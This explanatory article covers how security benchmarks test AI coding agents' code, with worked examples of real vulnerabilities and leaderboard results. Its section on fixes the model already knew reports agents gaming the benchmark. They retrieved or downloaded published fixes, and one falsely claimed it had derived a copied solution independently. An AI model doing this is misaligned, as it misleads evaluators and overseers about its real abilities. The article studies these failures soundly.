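# Threat modelling and adversarial testing by AI coding assistants

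## What an attacker changes about writing and testing code

AI coding assistants use a language model to write, edit and test software at a person's request. Most of the code they write does what the person asked for, but much less of it withstands inputs chosen to break it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), a benchmark report from the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Code running Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 on a set of coding tasks from real projects. The assistant produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks, but only 37.4% of the solutions both worked and passed security tests that the assistant could not see.

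Two skills are relevant to that gap. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how. Adversarial testing means running a program on inputs chosen to make it fail. The vocabulary comes from human engineers, who practised both long before language models could code.

### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model states what a system must protect, who might attack it, what the attackers control and how they could do harm. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, explains related terms using the example of a house, where a burglar is a threat, a weak door lock is a vulnerability, picking the lock is an attack and a strong deadbolt is a mitigation. Both this guide and the *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, organise the work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong,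 what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

For someone writing code, the most useful part of a threat model is usually the list of things an attacker controls. Attacker-controlled input is any data that reaches a program and whose content a hostile person can choose. Examples include a comment typed into a web form, the name of an uploaded file, and a hidden field in a checkout form, which a customer can edit before sending. A trust boundary is the point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Tufts University's examples are the line between the public internet and a private network, and the line between two separate processes on the same machine. Code on the trusted side may need to check whatever arrives, or refuse it.

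The code of a single function often does not show where these boundaries lie. A function that opens a file by name may be safe if the name comes from a settings file that only the administrator can edit, but the same function may let a stranger read the password file if the name comes from a web request. A programmer or a model has to know where the data came from, and that information may be several files away or not in the code at all.

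Engineers therefore tend to begin with the whole system. They usually draw a diagram of how data flows between its parts, then go through it with a standard list of threats (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). The best-known list is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of its six categories. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* defines the categories, and Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each with the security property it breaks.

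| Threat | Property it breaks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone poses as another user or system, for instance by logging in with a stolen password. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or code without permission, in a database or on its way across a network. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone does a thing and later denies it, and no record can prove otherwise. |
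| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone reads data they have no right to see. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone makes the system unusable for its legitimate users, for instance by flooding it with requests. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains powers reserved for others, such as an administrator's. |

Microsoft's trainers used to ask people just to brainstorm threats, but found that giving them a structure worked much better. Even with a list of categories, people can't tell when to stop looking. Adamov and colleagues point out that completeness is hard to judge without an outside standard, because the experts who write reference answers also miss threats and disagree with one another.

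Two public catalogues record what goes wrong in practice. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* contains 944 of them, each with a number. CWE-787, for example, is writing data outside the memory set aside for it. The CVE register lists specific flaws in specific products, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, as CVE Program's *About CVE* explains. Each record has a CVE identifier and usually names the flaw's CWE type.

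### Testing against chance and testing against an opponent

A functional test checks that a program does what was asked on expected inputs. To test a function that counts the days between two dates, a programmer might try a small sample of inputs, such as a few ordinary pairs, a leap year and two identical dates. If the function handles those, it will probably handle similar inputs, which are mostly what users will supply.

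A security property such as "no visitor can read another visitor's messages" is a claim about every request that any visitor could send. In symbols, if *A* is the set of inputs an attacker can choose, *f* is the program and *P* is the property, security requires that *P*(*f*(*x*)) hold for all *x* in *A*. A single exception refutes the claim, no matter how many other inputs satisfy it, and the attacker chooses which *x* to try.

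Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguished three levels of difficulty in programming. At the first, a programmer keeps working on the code until it does what it should. Reliable software is harder because it must also survive random errors and mistakes, a setting Schneier called "Murphy's computer". Secure software is harder still because an attacker causes the errors deliberately. Schneier called this "programming Satan's computer", a phrase Anderson had coined in a paper with Roger Needham.

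A calculation shows how far apart the last two levels are. Suppose that one input in a million triggers a flaw and that a tester draws inputs at random. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss the flaw is 0.999999 to the power 1,000, or about 99.9%. The tester would need roughly 693,000 tests for an even chance of hitting it and about three million for a 95% chance. These figures don't apply to an attacker who reads the code, finds the condition under which the program misbehaves, and works out an input that meets it. That attacker may need only one attempt, so the input's rarity protects users only from accidents.

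The number of flaws in a large program gives the attacker a further advantage. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Information Security is Hard*, a summary of a paper by Anderson, reproduces his example of a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug in that time. On the same assumptions, a defender who tests for a million hours finds about a thousand bugs, with only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

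The arithmetic is somewhat unfair to defenders, though, because it assumes purely random testing, which is a weak method. Fuzzing tools run a program on many mutated inputs, and many of these tools keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutate those further. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, reports that this kind of feedback substantially outperforms random exploration at finding vulnerabilities. It also reports that tests written by language models often lack grounding in the structure of the program, since the model typically receives source code as plain text, without the maps of data flow that analysis tools can compute.

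### Two correct steps in the wrong order

A vulnerability in the Python library html-sanitizer (CVE-2024-34078), public since May 2024 and long since fixed, shows how a flaw can get through ordinary testing.

Web pages use angle brackets to mark tags, which are instructions to the browser, such as to set a word in bold or run a script. If a site displays comments unchecked, a visitor can post a script that runs in the browser of everyone who reads the comment. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or CWE-79. The usual defence is a sanitiser. *HTML sanitizer*, the public description of one such library on PyPI, describes the library as usable on text from untrusted sources. The library allows a short list of tags, such as headings and emphasis, and removes everything else, always including scripts.

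The same description lists another goal, to "normalize unicode". Unicode is the standard that gives a number to every character in the world's writing systems, and it contains many near-duplicates. The micro sign used in scientific units, for example, is a separate character from the Greek letter mu. Normalisation replaces such variants with one agreed form. By default, html-sanitizer used NFKC, a form that merges characters aggressively and loses information. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFKC for identifiers and a milder form, NFC, for general text.

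Both operations are reasonable. NIST's *CVE-2024-34078 Detail* (2024), the official US record of the flaw, attributes it to timing. The library normalised the text at the end, and some Unicode characters normalise to angle brackets. An attack would have worked as follows.

1. The attacker submits text in which look-alike characters stand where the angle brackets of a tag would be.
2. The cleaning step searches for tags. The look-alikes are ordinary text as far as HTML is concerned, so it finds no tag and, correctly, leaves the text alone.
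3. Normalisation turns the look-alikes into real angle brackets.
4. The site sends the result to a reader's browser, which finds a tag that no step has checked.

If cleaning works, *clean*(*x*) contains no forbidden tag, whatever *x* is. Normalisation can turn safe text into unsafe text, so *normalise*(*clean*(*x*)) may be unsafe. Cleaning last prevents this, so *clean*(*normalise*(*x*)) is safe for every *x*. The repair in version 2.4.2 needed no new check. According to Compagna, the developers moved normalisation to the start. GitHub's *Arbitrary HTML present after sanitization because of unicode normalization* (2024) suggested that users who could not upgrade normalise the text themselves beforehand.

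Ordinary tests would pass on the flawed version. A test of the cleaning step feeds in a forbidden tag, typed with normal brackets, and confirms that it disappears. A test of normalisation feeds in some harmless variant characters and confirms that the standard ones come out. Measuring which lines of code the tests execute would not have exposed the flaw either, because with the default settings every input, hostile or not, passes through both steps. The flaw appears only when an input engages the two steps together in a way no normal user would have reason to try. It therefore stayed in circulation for more than two years before the fix. Debian's *CVE-2024-34078* lists version 1.9.1 as vulnerable, and a changelog from Debian (2023) dates the later version 1.9.3 to January 2022.

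This kind of mistake was already known. MITRE's *CWE-180*, which dates from 2006, describes programs that validate input before converting it to its standard form. In MITRE's example, a program checks that a file path starts in an approved folder and only then resolves the parts of the path that lead back out of it. CMU SEI's *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a Java coding rule, covers the Unicode case almost exactly. However, the official record of the html-sanitizer flaw lists its consequence, cross-site scripting (CWE-79), and omits CWE-180, its cause. A programmer could not have learned from that label that input must be converted before it is validated.

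### What an adversarial test requires

Writing a test that catches this flaw requires three separate tasks, and a person or a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

The tester needs a hypothesis about the fault, which here might be "a later step can undo what the cleaning step guaranteed". Someone reading the code line by line could easily miss this, because every line does its job. The tester is more likely to think of it by asking what must still be true when the function returns, and which operations after the cleaning step could make it false. A much vaguer idea, such as "test the sanitiser with strange characters", could produce hundreds of tests that miss the fault.

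The tester must then construct an input that reaches the fault. For html-sanitizer, the input must contain characters that NFKC converts to angle brackets, arranged so that the converted text forms a forbidden tag. It must also survive the library's other processing, such as removing empty elements and merging neighbouring ones, and the setting that selects NFKC must be on. A tester who suspects the right fault can still write a test that passes on the faulty program because the input never reaches the fault. Such a test is arguably worse than no test, since it looks like evidence of safety.

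Finally, a test needs a way to decide whether a result is correct, called a test oracle. Fuzzing relies heavily on crashes as a convenient oracle, but the flawed html-sanitizer returned a tidy string instead of crashing. A tester who ran the program and recorded its output as the expected answer would have written a test that expects the vulnerable behaviour. An oracle can also be too strict. One secure sanitiser might delete the disguised tag and another might display it as harmless text, so a test that requires one exact string would fail one of them. Compagna found a similar problem in the benchmark itself, where a small set of tasks had security tests that required implementation details nobody was likely to guess. Endor Labs excluded them from its scores. A better oracle for the sanitiser checks the security property itself, which is that a browser finds no tag outside the permitted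 list in the processed output.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and revises its work. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. Claude Code is one example. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use one, perhaps to open a file. The harness then opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. This repeats, often dozens of times, until the model gives a final answer without requesting another tool.

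Compagna's benchmark included the html-sanitizer flaw, and the log of Fable 5.1's attempt is a fair example of the loop. The benchmark removed the library's main method, about 300 lines, and the agent had to write it again. Its instructions included a general request to follow security best practices but no mention of a past vulnerability. The agent read the remaining code, the tests, the documentation and an old list of changes before writing anything. It then wrote the method one section at a time, running the 34 functional tests and fixing failures after each section. The session took just under 20 minutes.

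The loop may explain why an agent would tend to stop once the visible tests pass. A failing test returns an error message, often with a line number, which gives the model something definite to repair. If nobody has written a security test, a passing suite gives the agent no sign that anything is missing. A method that normalises at the end should pass the same 34 tests as one that normalises at the start. To prefer the secure version, the model has to consider on its own what an attacker would do, when all its feedback indicates that the job is done.

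Fable 5.1 did so in this case. It put normalisation first and also stripped out control characters that might get past the parser, which the library's own fix did not do. That fix had been public for more than two years, so the model could have remembered it, but Compagna found no reference to the vulnerability in the log and very little resemblance between the two pieces of code. Every other combination of model and harness on Endor Labs' leaderboard failed the task.

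## Features added to existing projects: functional tests against security tests

The html-sanitizer task comes from SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues presented in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026). Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an agent and accepting the result with little review. In each SusVibes task, an agent has to add a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely. The current version has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects and covers 79 CWE types. The first version, from December 2025, had 200 tasks and gave somewhat different scores.

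### From a security fix to a feature request

Zhao and colleagues began with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes in open-source software. They kept the 450 or so that concerned reasonably modern Python code and in which the programmers had changed the project's tests along with the code. The open-source harness SWE-agent carried out most of the remaining procedure, which was largely automatic and ran as follows for each fix.

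1. Take the commit that fixed the vulnerability. (A commit is a saved set of changes to a project.) The tests that came with the fix become the security tests.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix, which still has the flaw. The tests already in that version become the functional tests.
3. Delete the vulnerable feature from the older version, along with some of the code around it. Working from the older version keeps the fix out of the agent's sight.
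4. Write a request for the missing feature in the style of an ordinary GitHub issue, without mentioning security.
5. Compare the request with the fixed code line by line. If the fixed code does something that the request neither states nor implies, return to step 3 and delete a larger region.
6. Give the agent under test the incomplete project and the request. When it finishes, run the functional tests and then the security tests, which it has never seen.

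Before accepting a task, Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the old vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. The functional tests in SusVibes therefore cannot detect the flaw. Every task has at least one working but insecure solution, the one the original programmer wrote.

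The projects average 236,000 lines of code. The reference solutions change an average of 175 lines, about 30 of which are for the security fix.

### Working code that kept the flaw

Zhao and colleagues report two scores. FuncPass is the share of all tasks whose solution passes the functional tests. SecPass is the share of all tasks whose solution passes both the functional and security tests. They ran four models in three harnesses (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code) and gave each agent one attempt per task.

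SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code. Its solutions passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks (FuncPass), but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8% (SecPass). On the remaining 45.2% of tasks, the code worked but was insecure, which means 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests. No combination of agent and model had a SecPass above 12.9%, even though every prompt included an instruction to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised SecPass for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet only to 15.1%.

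A model's SecPass depends partly on how much working code it produces. To measure security separately, Zhao and colleagues compared the four models only on tasks that all of them had got to work. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the least working code, but its code was secure on 30.4% of these tasks, against 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, produced more than twice as much working code but was secure on only 21.4%. These percentages are based on few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 in any harness and the comparison includes only tasks that all four models solved.

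One failure involved Django, a widely used web framework. The agent had to write `verify_password()`, which compares a typed password with the stored record. Django stores passwords as hashes, scrambled forms that are deliberately slow to compute. Some accounts have no usable password, so the correct answer for them is always "no", and the agent's code returned it immediately.

The agent's code correctly rejected logins to accounts without a usable password, but it did so too quickly. Django runs a slow calculation even for usernames that don't exist, so that every failed login takes about the same time. With the agent's code, logins to accounts without a usable password failed measurably sooner than logins with unregistered usernames. An attacker who timed the responses could work out that such an account existed and then target its owner, for instance with phishing. The secure version runs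 a dummy calculation to fill the time. Both versions would pass a functional test that checks only the returned value.

Zhao and colleagues describe three more solutions that worked but were insecure. In buildbot, a tool that builds and tests software automatically, the agent's code for redirecting users after login copied the destination into the header of the web server's response without removing line breaks. A line break starts a new header line, so an attacker who supplied the destination could add header lines, such as one that sets a cookie. In Wagtail, a system for editing websites, the agent placed link addresses in pages without checking that they were web addresses rather than scripts. In aiohttp-session, a library that keeps users logged in, the agent's code read a session's maximum age and start time but never compared them, so a stolen cookie would have worked indefinitely.

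The buildbot and Wagtail flaws are missing checks on attacker-controlled input, and a careful programmer could spot them by asking where the data came from. The Django flaw is harder to see from the function alone, because the early return is harmless unless another part of the login process takes longer.

### The Agent Security League

Newer models do better on SusVibes tasks, which Endor Labs uses to rank them in its Agent Security League. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes the method. The first three rows below come from the June 2026 version of Endor Labs' leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The others come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Codex is OpenAI's harness.

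| Date (2026) | Harness and model | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| July | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
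| September | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Opus 4.6 produced far more working code than Claude 4 Sonnet, yet about the same share of it was secure. The later models improved on security as well. By Haynes's count, 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions passed the security tests, and the other 57% failed. GPT-6 Astra followed on 8 September with a similar result.

Two models from different companies scored within 1.4 points of each other, which Haynes argues looks more like a property of the problem than a weakness of either model. Two results seem like weak evidence for that. The share was around 30% for the previous generation, and these scores are no evidence that it has now reached a ceiling.

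The League's figures are not strictly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. The League scores 179 of the first version's 200 tasks, leaving out 21 that Compagna judged unfair. Its prompt also asks for good security practice, but adds a list of forbidden ways to find an existing fix. When a run breaks off without a usable solution, Endor Labs resumes it up to five times. Endor Labs also counts a solution as a failure if it concludes that the model remembered the published fix, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed the project's history but left remembered fixes in the score.

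Both groups tested SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which gives some idea of how much this matters. Its SecPass was 10.5% in the first version of SusVibes, 7.5% when Compagna repeated that experiment, 7.8% under the League's rules and 11.8% in the current version of SusVibes. This spread of about four points is much too small to explain a rise to 37.4%. But Claude 4 Sonnet is an old model, and the treatment of remembered fixes affects some newer models more.

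### Fixes that the model already knew

The fix for every SusVibes task is in the project's public history, and agents in early League runs often retrieved it. Compagna confirmed 163 such cases in 200 tasks for SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6, and removing them cut SecPass from 64.0% to 1.5%. After Endor Labs hid the project history, some agents downloaded the corrected file from GitHub instead.

Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.8, while working on Mako, a library for generating web pages, found a corrected copy of the library installed elsewhere in its workspace and reproduced the relevant code character for character. It then wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently, but the log contained no earlier draft or hypothesis of that solution.

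An evaluator can close these routes by cutting off the network and cleaning the workspace, but those steps don't remove fixes the model memorised from its training data. In June 2026 Compagna re-examined most of the runs then on the leaderboard and confirmed 182 cases of cheating, 137 of which relied on memorised fixes. In a task from Plone, a content management system, the model reproduced comments from the published fix about which files browsers may display and which they must download, although that text appeared nowhere in the task.

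To find memorised solves, Endor Labs scans the agent's log and measures how closely its code resembles the published fix. A language model then reviews the suspicious cases and decides which were memorised. Compagna showed in the report on Fable 5.1 that removing memorised solves affects some models' scores much more than others. Opus 5's SecPass fell from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.0's from 31.8% to 19.6%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 41.3% to 37.4%. This moved Opus 5 from five points ahead of Fable 5.1 to five points behind.

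If the detection is roughly right, Opus 5's true score on unfamiliar code probably lies between the two figures. The higher figure includes memorised answers, and the lower one counts all of those tasks as failures, although the model might have solved some of them without memorisation. Detection is uncertain, however, because a model can reuse a memorised idea in new code. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases, the model recalled the structure of the known fix but implemented it differently, and it is debatable whether that counts as cheating.

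*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that memorisation does not explain the recent gains. The detection system flagged 16 of Astra's solutions, but the review cleared all of them, so Astra's SecPass was 34.1% with or without the correction. That is nearly three times the best score in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Some of Astra's solutions could still be based on memorised material, but too loosely for the system to detect.

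Memory can also make code less secure. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This is unsurprising, since a flawed version may have been public for years before anyone fixed it. The League's correction removes solves that memory helped with, but it cannot restore those that memory prevented.

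### What a pass or a failure means

The 21 tasks that the League leaves out have security tests that can reject secure code. One involved a flaw that let attackers insert extra attributes into web pages built with Jinja, a template library. The published fix rejected attribute names containing spaces, and the test required the exact wording of its error message. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 rejected a wider range of dangerous characters but failed because it worded the error differently. Endor Labs keeps these tasks to detect agents that have seen the fix, since an agent that produces the exact wording probably has.

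For the current version of SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues asked five software engineers to check the security tests. The engineers judged that 6.5% depended on the original programmer's implementation and that another 44.0% tested the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. They then rewrote the faulty tests where they could. This makes the current version fairer than the first, which the League used for its published scores.

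The scoring program has also made mistakes. In a task from the image library Pillow, it allowed up to three failed tests because some of the project's tests failed for unrelated reasons. One solution failed only two tests and passed, although one of them was the security test. Compagna corrected this kind of error in June 2026 by checking the relevant security tests individually.

Scores also vary between runs, and Endor Labs sometimes revises them. Compagna ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, got SecPass scores from 25% to 35%, and recommends treating League scores as uncertain by at least two or three points. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) gave that model a SecPass of 23.5% in July, but the September reports list 20.1%. Fable 5.1 appears with both 37.4% and 36.9%, a difference of one task. Fable 5.1's lead of about three points over GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak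 evidence that it writes safer code.

The security tests, which average 3.5 per task, check only for the one flaw that the project once had, so an agent that avoids that flaw but introduces a different one still passes. SecPass therefore overstates how much of the code is secure, although overly strict tests have the opposite effect.

Each task comes from a place where a programmer made a security mistake that somebody later found and fixed. Much everyday code carries no comparable risk, so 57% is not an estimate of how often working code from Fable 5.1 is vulnerable in general. The scores also do not show whether agents are more or less careful than people. The original programmers would score zero, but only because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where those programmers had made mistakes. A fair comparison would need other programmers to attempt the same tasks.

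### Returning to the moment of the mistake

SusVibes starts from the version just before the fix, which may be years after the flaw entered the project. By then the surrounding code has often changed, and the request may be very different from what the programmer was trying to do when they introduced the flaw. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises SusVibes for this, and its own benchmark puts the agent in that programmer's position.

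Finding that position is difficult because vulnerability records rarely include the commit that introduced the flaw. Chen and colleagues collected 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ software, each with a program that triggers it. An algorithm that traces the history of the repaired lines found a candidate commit for 1,632 of them. They then ran each program to check that it triggered the vulnerability at the candidate commit, but not in the version just before it or in the fixed version. Only 254 vulnerabilities passed, and further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects.

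The agent receives the version of the project before the commit that introduced the vulnerability, along with a description of the change the programmer was making. Chen and colleagues check its code in three ways. The project's tests must give the same results as with the programmer's version, the program that triggers the original vulnerability must fail, and a static scan, which searches the source for known insecure patterns, must find no new problem. The scan is meant to catch flaws that the original programmer did not make, which SusVibes does not check for.

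SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that passed all three checks for 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions failed on security. That failure rate is lower than the 79.3% on SusVibes, but the model is newer and the flaws are different. All 105 involve memory, such as writing past the end of a buffer, rather than logins or web requests.

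Chen and colleagues manually inspected 120 programs that the static scan had flagged. They found that 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions, and the remaining half were false alarms. These false alarms should not change the overall results much, since only 4.9% of all solutions failed because of the scan alone.

Their results also show that agents don't simply repeat human errors. Almost half of the tasks involve overflows in heap memory (CWE-122), the area a program uses for data of varying size, but only about 10% of the agents' attempts at these tasks produced working code with the original flaw. The rate was 33% for CWE-120, copying data without checking its size, but that figure comes from only seven tasks.

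SecureVibeBench was first called SecureAgentBench. Benchmark comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues use the old name, and the details they give, such as reference solutions averaging 42.5 lines, match those of SecureVibeBench. Both names refer to the same tasks and findings, so results cited under each should not count as independent confirmation.

### A check from outside the company

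Endor Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security tools for coding agents, one of which it advertises at the end of its leaderboard page. Low SecPass scores help make the case for such tools, as does Haynes's argument that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions would cost about $7,800 in engineers' time, compared with $672 to generate the whole set. That estimate assumes half an hour per solution at $100 an hour, and faster reviews would lower it proportionally.

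There are still reasons to take the scores seriously. University researchers built the underlying benchmark, and when Compagna repeated four of their experiments, the SecPass scores were within three points of the originals. Excluding the unfair tasks raises the scores, which does not help Endor Labs commercially. But removing memorised solves lowers them, and the company alone decides which solves count as memorised.

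The best outside check is LSCBench, a benchmark published in October 2026 by Wu and colleagues, who work mostly at Alibaba and the National University of Singapore. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in seven programming languages, into three tasks of different sizes, in which the agent fills in missing functions, rewrites whole files, or rebuilds a large part of the project. Some of the vulnerabilities came from an existing public collection, and security experts rewrote the tests for these because some of the old tests inspected the text of the code and would have accepted a vulnerable program with the right comments added. The new tests attack the running program and check the result.

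Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1%. Two of the models also appear in the League, with similar results. Claude Fable 5 scored 25.1% on these tasks and 19.6% in the League, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.7% and 20.1%.

The agreement is partly luck, because the conditions differed. Wu and colleagues favoured large and complicated fixes, counted memorised solutions in the score and did not remind the models about security. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 46.2%. A change in the prompt can therefore affect the score more than a new generation of model. Alibaba also has an interest in the results, since its model Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and was one of the six models tested. Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle.

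Across the six models in LSCBench, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, compared with 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should not contact, and 0.7% for information exposure. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to where the defence belongs. A buffer-size check sits next to the code that uses the buffer, and good programmers include one out of habit, whereas deciding which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse requires a policy that nobody has written down. The two lowest figures come from only seven and eight vulnerabilities, but all six models did badly on both groups.

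Fable 5.1 completed one task of the harder kind in the League, which every other combination on the leaderboard failed. The task involved Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. It once served its error log, which could contain sensitive data, to anyone on the network who requested it. According to Compagna, the agent read the code for serving files and noticed that these files bypassed the login check. It then put the log behind a page that requires a login.

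Agents completed fewer of the large tasks, which involved rebuilding part of a project, than of the small ones, which involved filling in functions. But every model's share of solutions that were both working and secure was at least as high on the large tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol it reached almost a third. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the code around a small gap leads an agent to reproduce the original, vulnerable design, whereas an agent with more to write chooses its own checks.

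Even the best model secured all three versions of a task for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. Its overall score was 25%. If it avoided each flaw either every time or never, the figure for all three versions would also be close to 25%. If each attempt succeeded independently 25% of the time, the figure would be under 2%. The models seem to fall between these two cases, and often avoid a flaw in one version but reproduce it in another.

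## Code written from scratch: exploit tests and static scans

The security tests in SusVibes check for a flaw that a human programmer once made. A new application has no such history, so evaluators have to decide which flaws to look for and how to recognise them. Some run the finished program and attack it. Others use a static scan, which examines the source code without running it. The two methods can give completely different results for the same code.

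### BaxBench: attacks on finished backends

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, store data and answer requests from strangers. BaxBench has 28 scenarios, such as searching files or converting a zip archive to text. The model has to write each one in 14 frameworks (ready-made code for common jobs such as reading requests), which makes 392 tasks.

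The evaluators start each finished application and send it ordinary requests to check that it works. They then run exploits that security experts wrote in advance. A path traversal exploit, for instance, requests a file outside the folder that the application is supposed to use, and succeeds if the application returns the file's contents. An application counts as secure only if every exploit fails.

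In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, Vero and colleagues could exploit about half of each model's working programs. Models struggled more with both correctness and security in less popular frameworks.

More recent models don't always score higher. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training safer coding agents that is unrelated to SecureVibeBench, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 57.9% of the tasks, slightly less than o1. Weak programming skill is unlikely to be the reason, since the same model solves 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in existing projects.

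*SecPI* (2026) suggests that BaxBench's unusual format may lower models' scores. The benchmark describes each application in OpenAPI, a formal notation for web interfaces, and normally expects the whole program in one reply. The SecPI team first trained its models on 6,776 tasks in the same format to get a measurable result. Wang and colleagues used an agent harness, so the one-reply rule probably doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the notation might.

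Security results from October 2026 look somewhat better than those from 2025. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of the 28 scenarios with no security reminder in the prompt. In FastAPI, a Python framework, 17 of 26 working programs withstood every exploit when the model answered directly, and 16 of 23 did when it worked as an agent. In Flask, another Python framework, 18 of 24 did when the model worked as an agent. Across the three runs, 70% of working programs withstood every exploit, compared with about half in 2025. Some of the improvement may come from an easier selection of frameworks, because FastAPI and Flask are both popular and the 2025 average includes the frameworks that models handle worst.

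"Secure" here means only that a program withstood the exploits written to test it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a follow-up to BaxBench by several of the same researchers, used a language model to write new tests and exploits for the same 28 scenarios. In six of them, the new exploits covered weaknesses that the originals missed. For example, BaxBench attacked the file-search and zip-to-text programs only with path traversal, while the new exploits also tried to pass commands to the operating system. BaxBench therefore probably overstates how many programs are secure.

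False alarms seem to be rarer. AutoBaxBuilder reports that a manual inspection of all 71 new exploits found only one unsound. It also tested agent harnesses, which improved the results slightly but left a clear gap between working code and secure code.

### The same application built twelve times

Real applications usually grow over several requests. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application through six successive prompts. Amplifying published their study, *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, in April. The prompts asked for logins, file uploads, search, an admin area, signed messages from an outside service, and settings for public release. They described these features in detail but left many security choices open, such as how to hash passwords. Each agent built the application six times, three in FastAPI and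 three in Next.js, a JavaScript framework.

Ong and Vikati then ran 33 tests against each application. The 25 first-tier tests checked requirements from the prompts, such as keeping ordinary users out of the administrators' pages. The other eight checked for protections that the prompts had not requested. Claude Code passed an average of 84.7% of the first-tier tests and Codex 83.3%, a difference much too small to rank them.

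The choice of framework mattered more. On FastAPI, Claude Code scored 96% all three times and Codex 92%. On Next.js, their scores ranged from 56% to 92% and averaged about 74%. Ong and Vikati report a 23-point gap between frameworks, which fits Claude Code's results, but Codex's gap was about 17 points.

Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the 23 points to FastAPI. Six of the tests cover jobs that its ready-made components handle, such as validating input, reading uploaded files and controlling which other websites may call the application. In Next.js the agents had to write or configure much of this themselves, and often got it wrong. Claude Code's upload feature accepted `.exe` program files in two of its three Next.js versions, although the prompt allowed only two data formats. They attribute the other half of the gap to the agents writing weaker security code without the framework's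 help.

That division is plausible but uncertain. The two versions also used different programming languages, and there were only three runs for each combination of agent and framework. All six Next.js applications failed the study's functional check, while all six FastAPI applications passed, so some of the lost points may reflect broken features rather than security flaws. For instance, one requirement was that the application accept requests from its own approved website. Refusing those requests is a fault, but it doesn't open the application to attack.

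Neither agent added much protection beyond what the prompts mentioned. Claude Code passed 41.7% of the second-tier tests and Codex 39.6%. All 12 applications blocked path traversal and passed a test of whether a stranger could find out which accounts exist. None limited repeated login attempts or sent the standard headers that turn on extra browser protections. Only three rejected a one-letter password. The tests did not include timing attacks, so they would have missed a leak like the one in the Django task.

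### Scanning one function at a time

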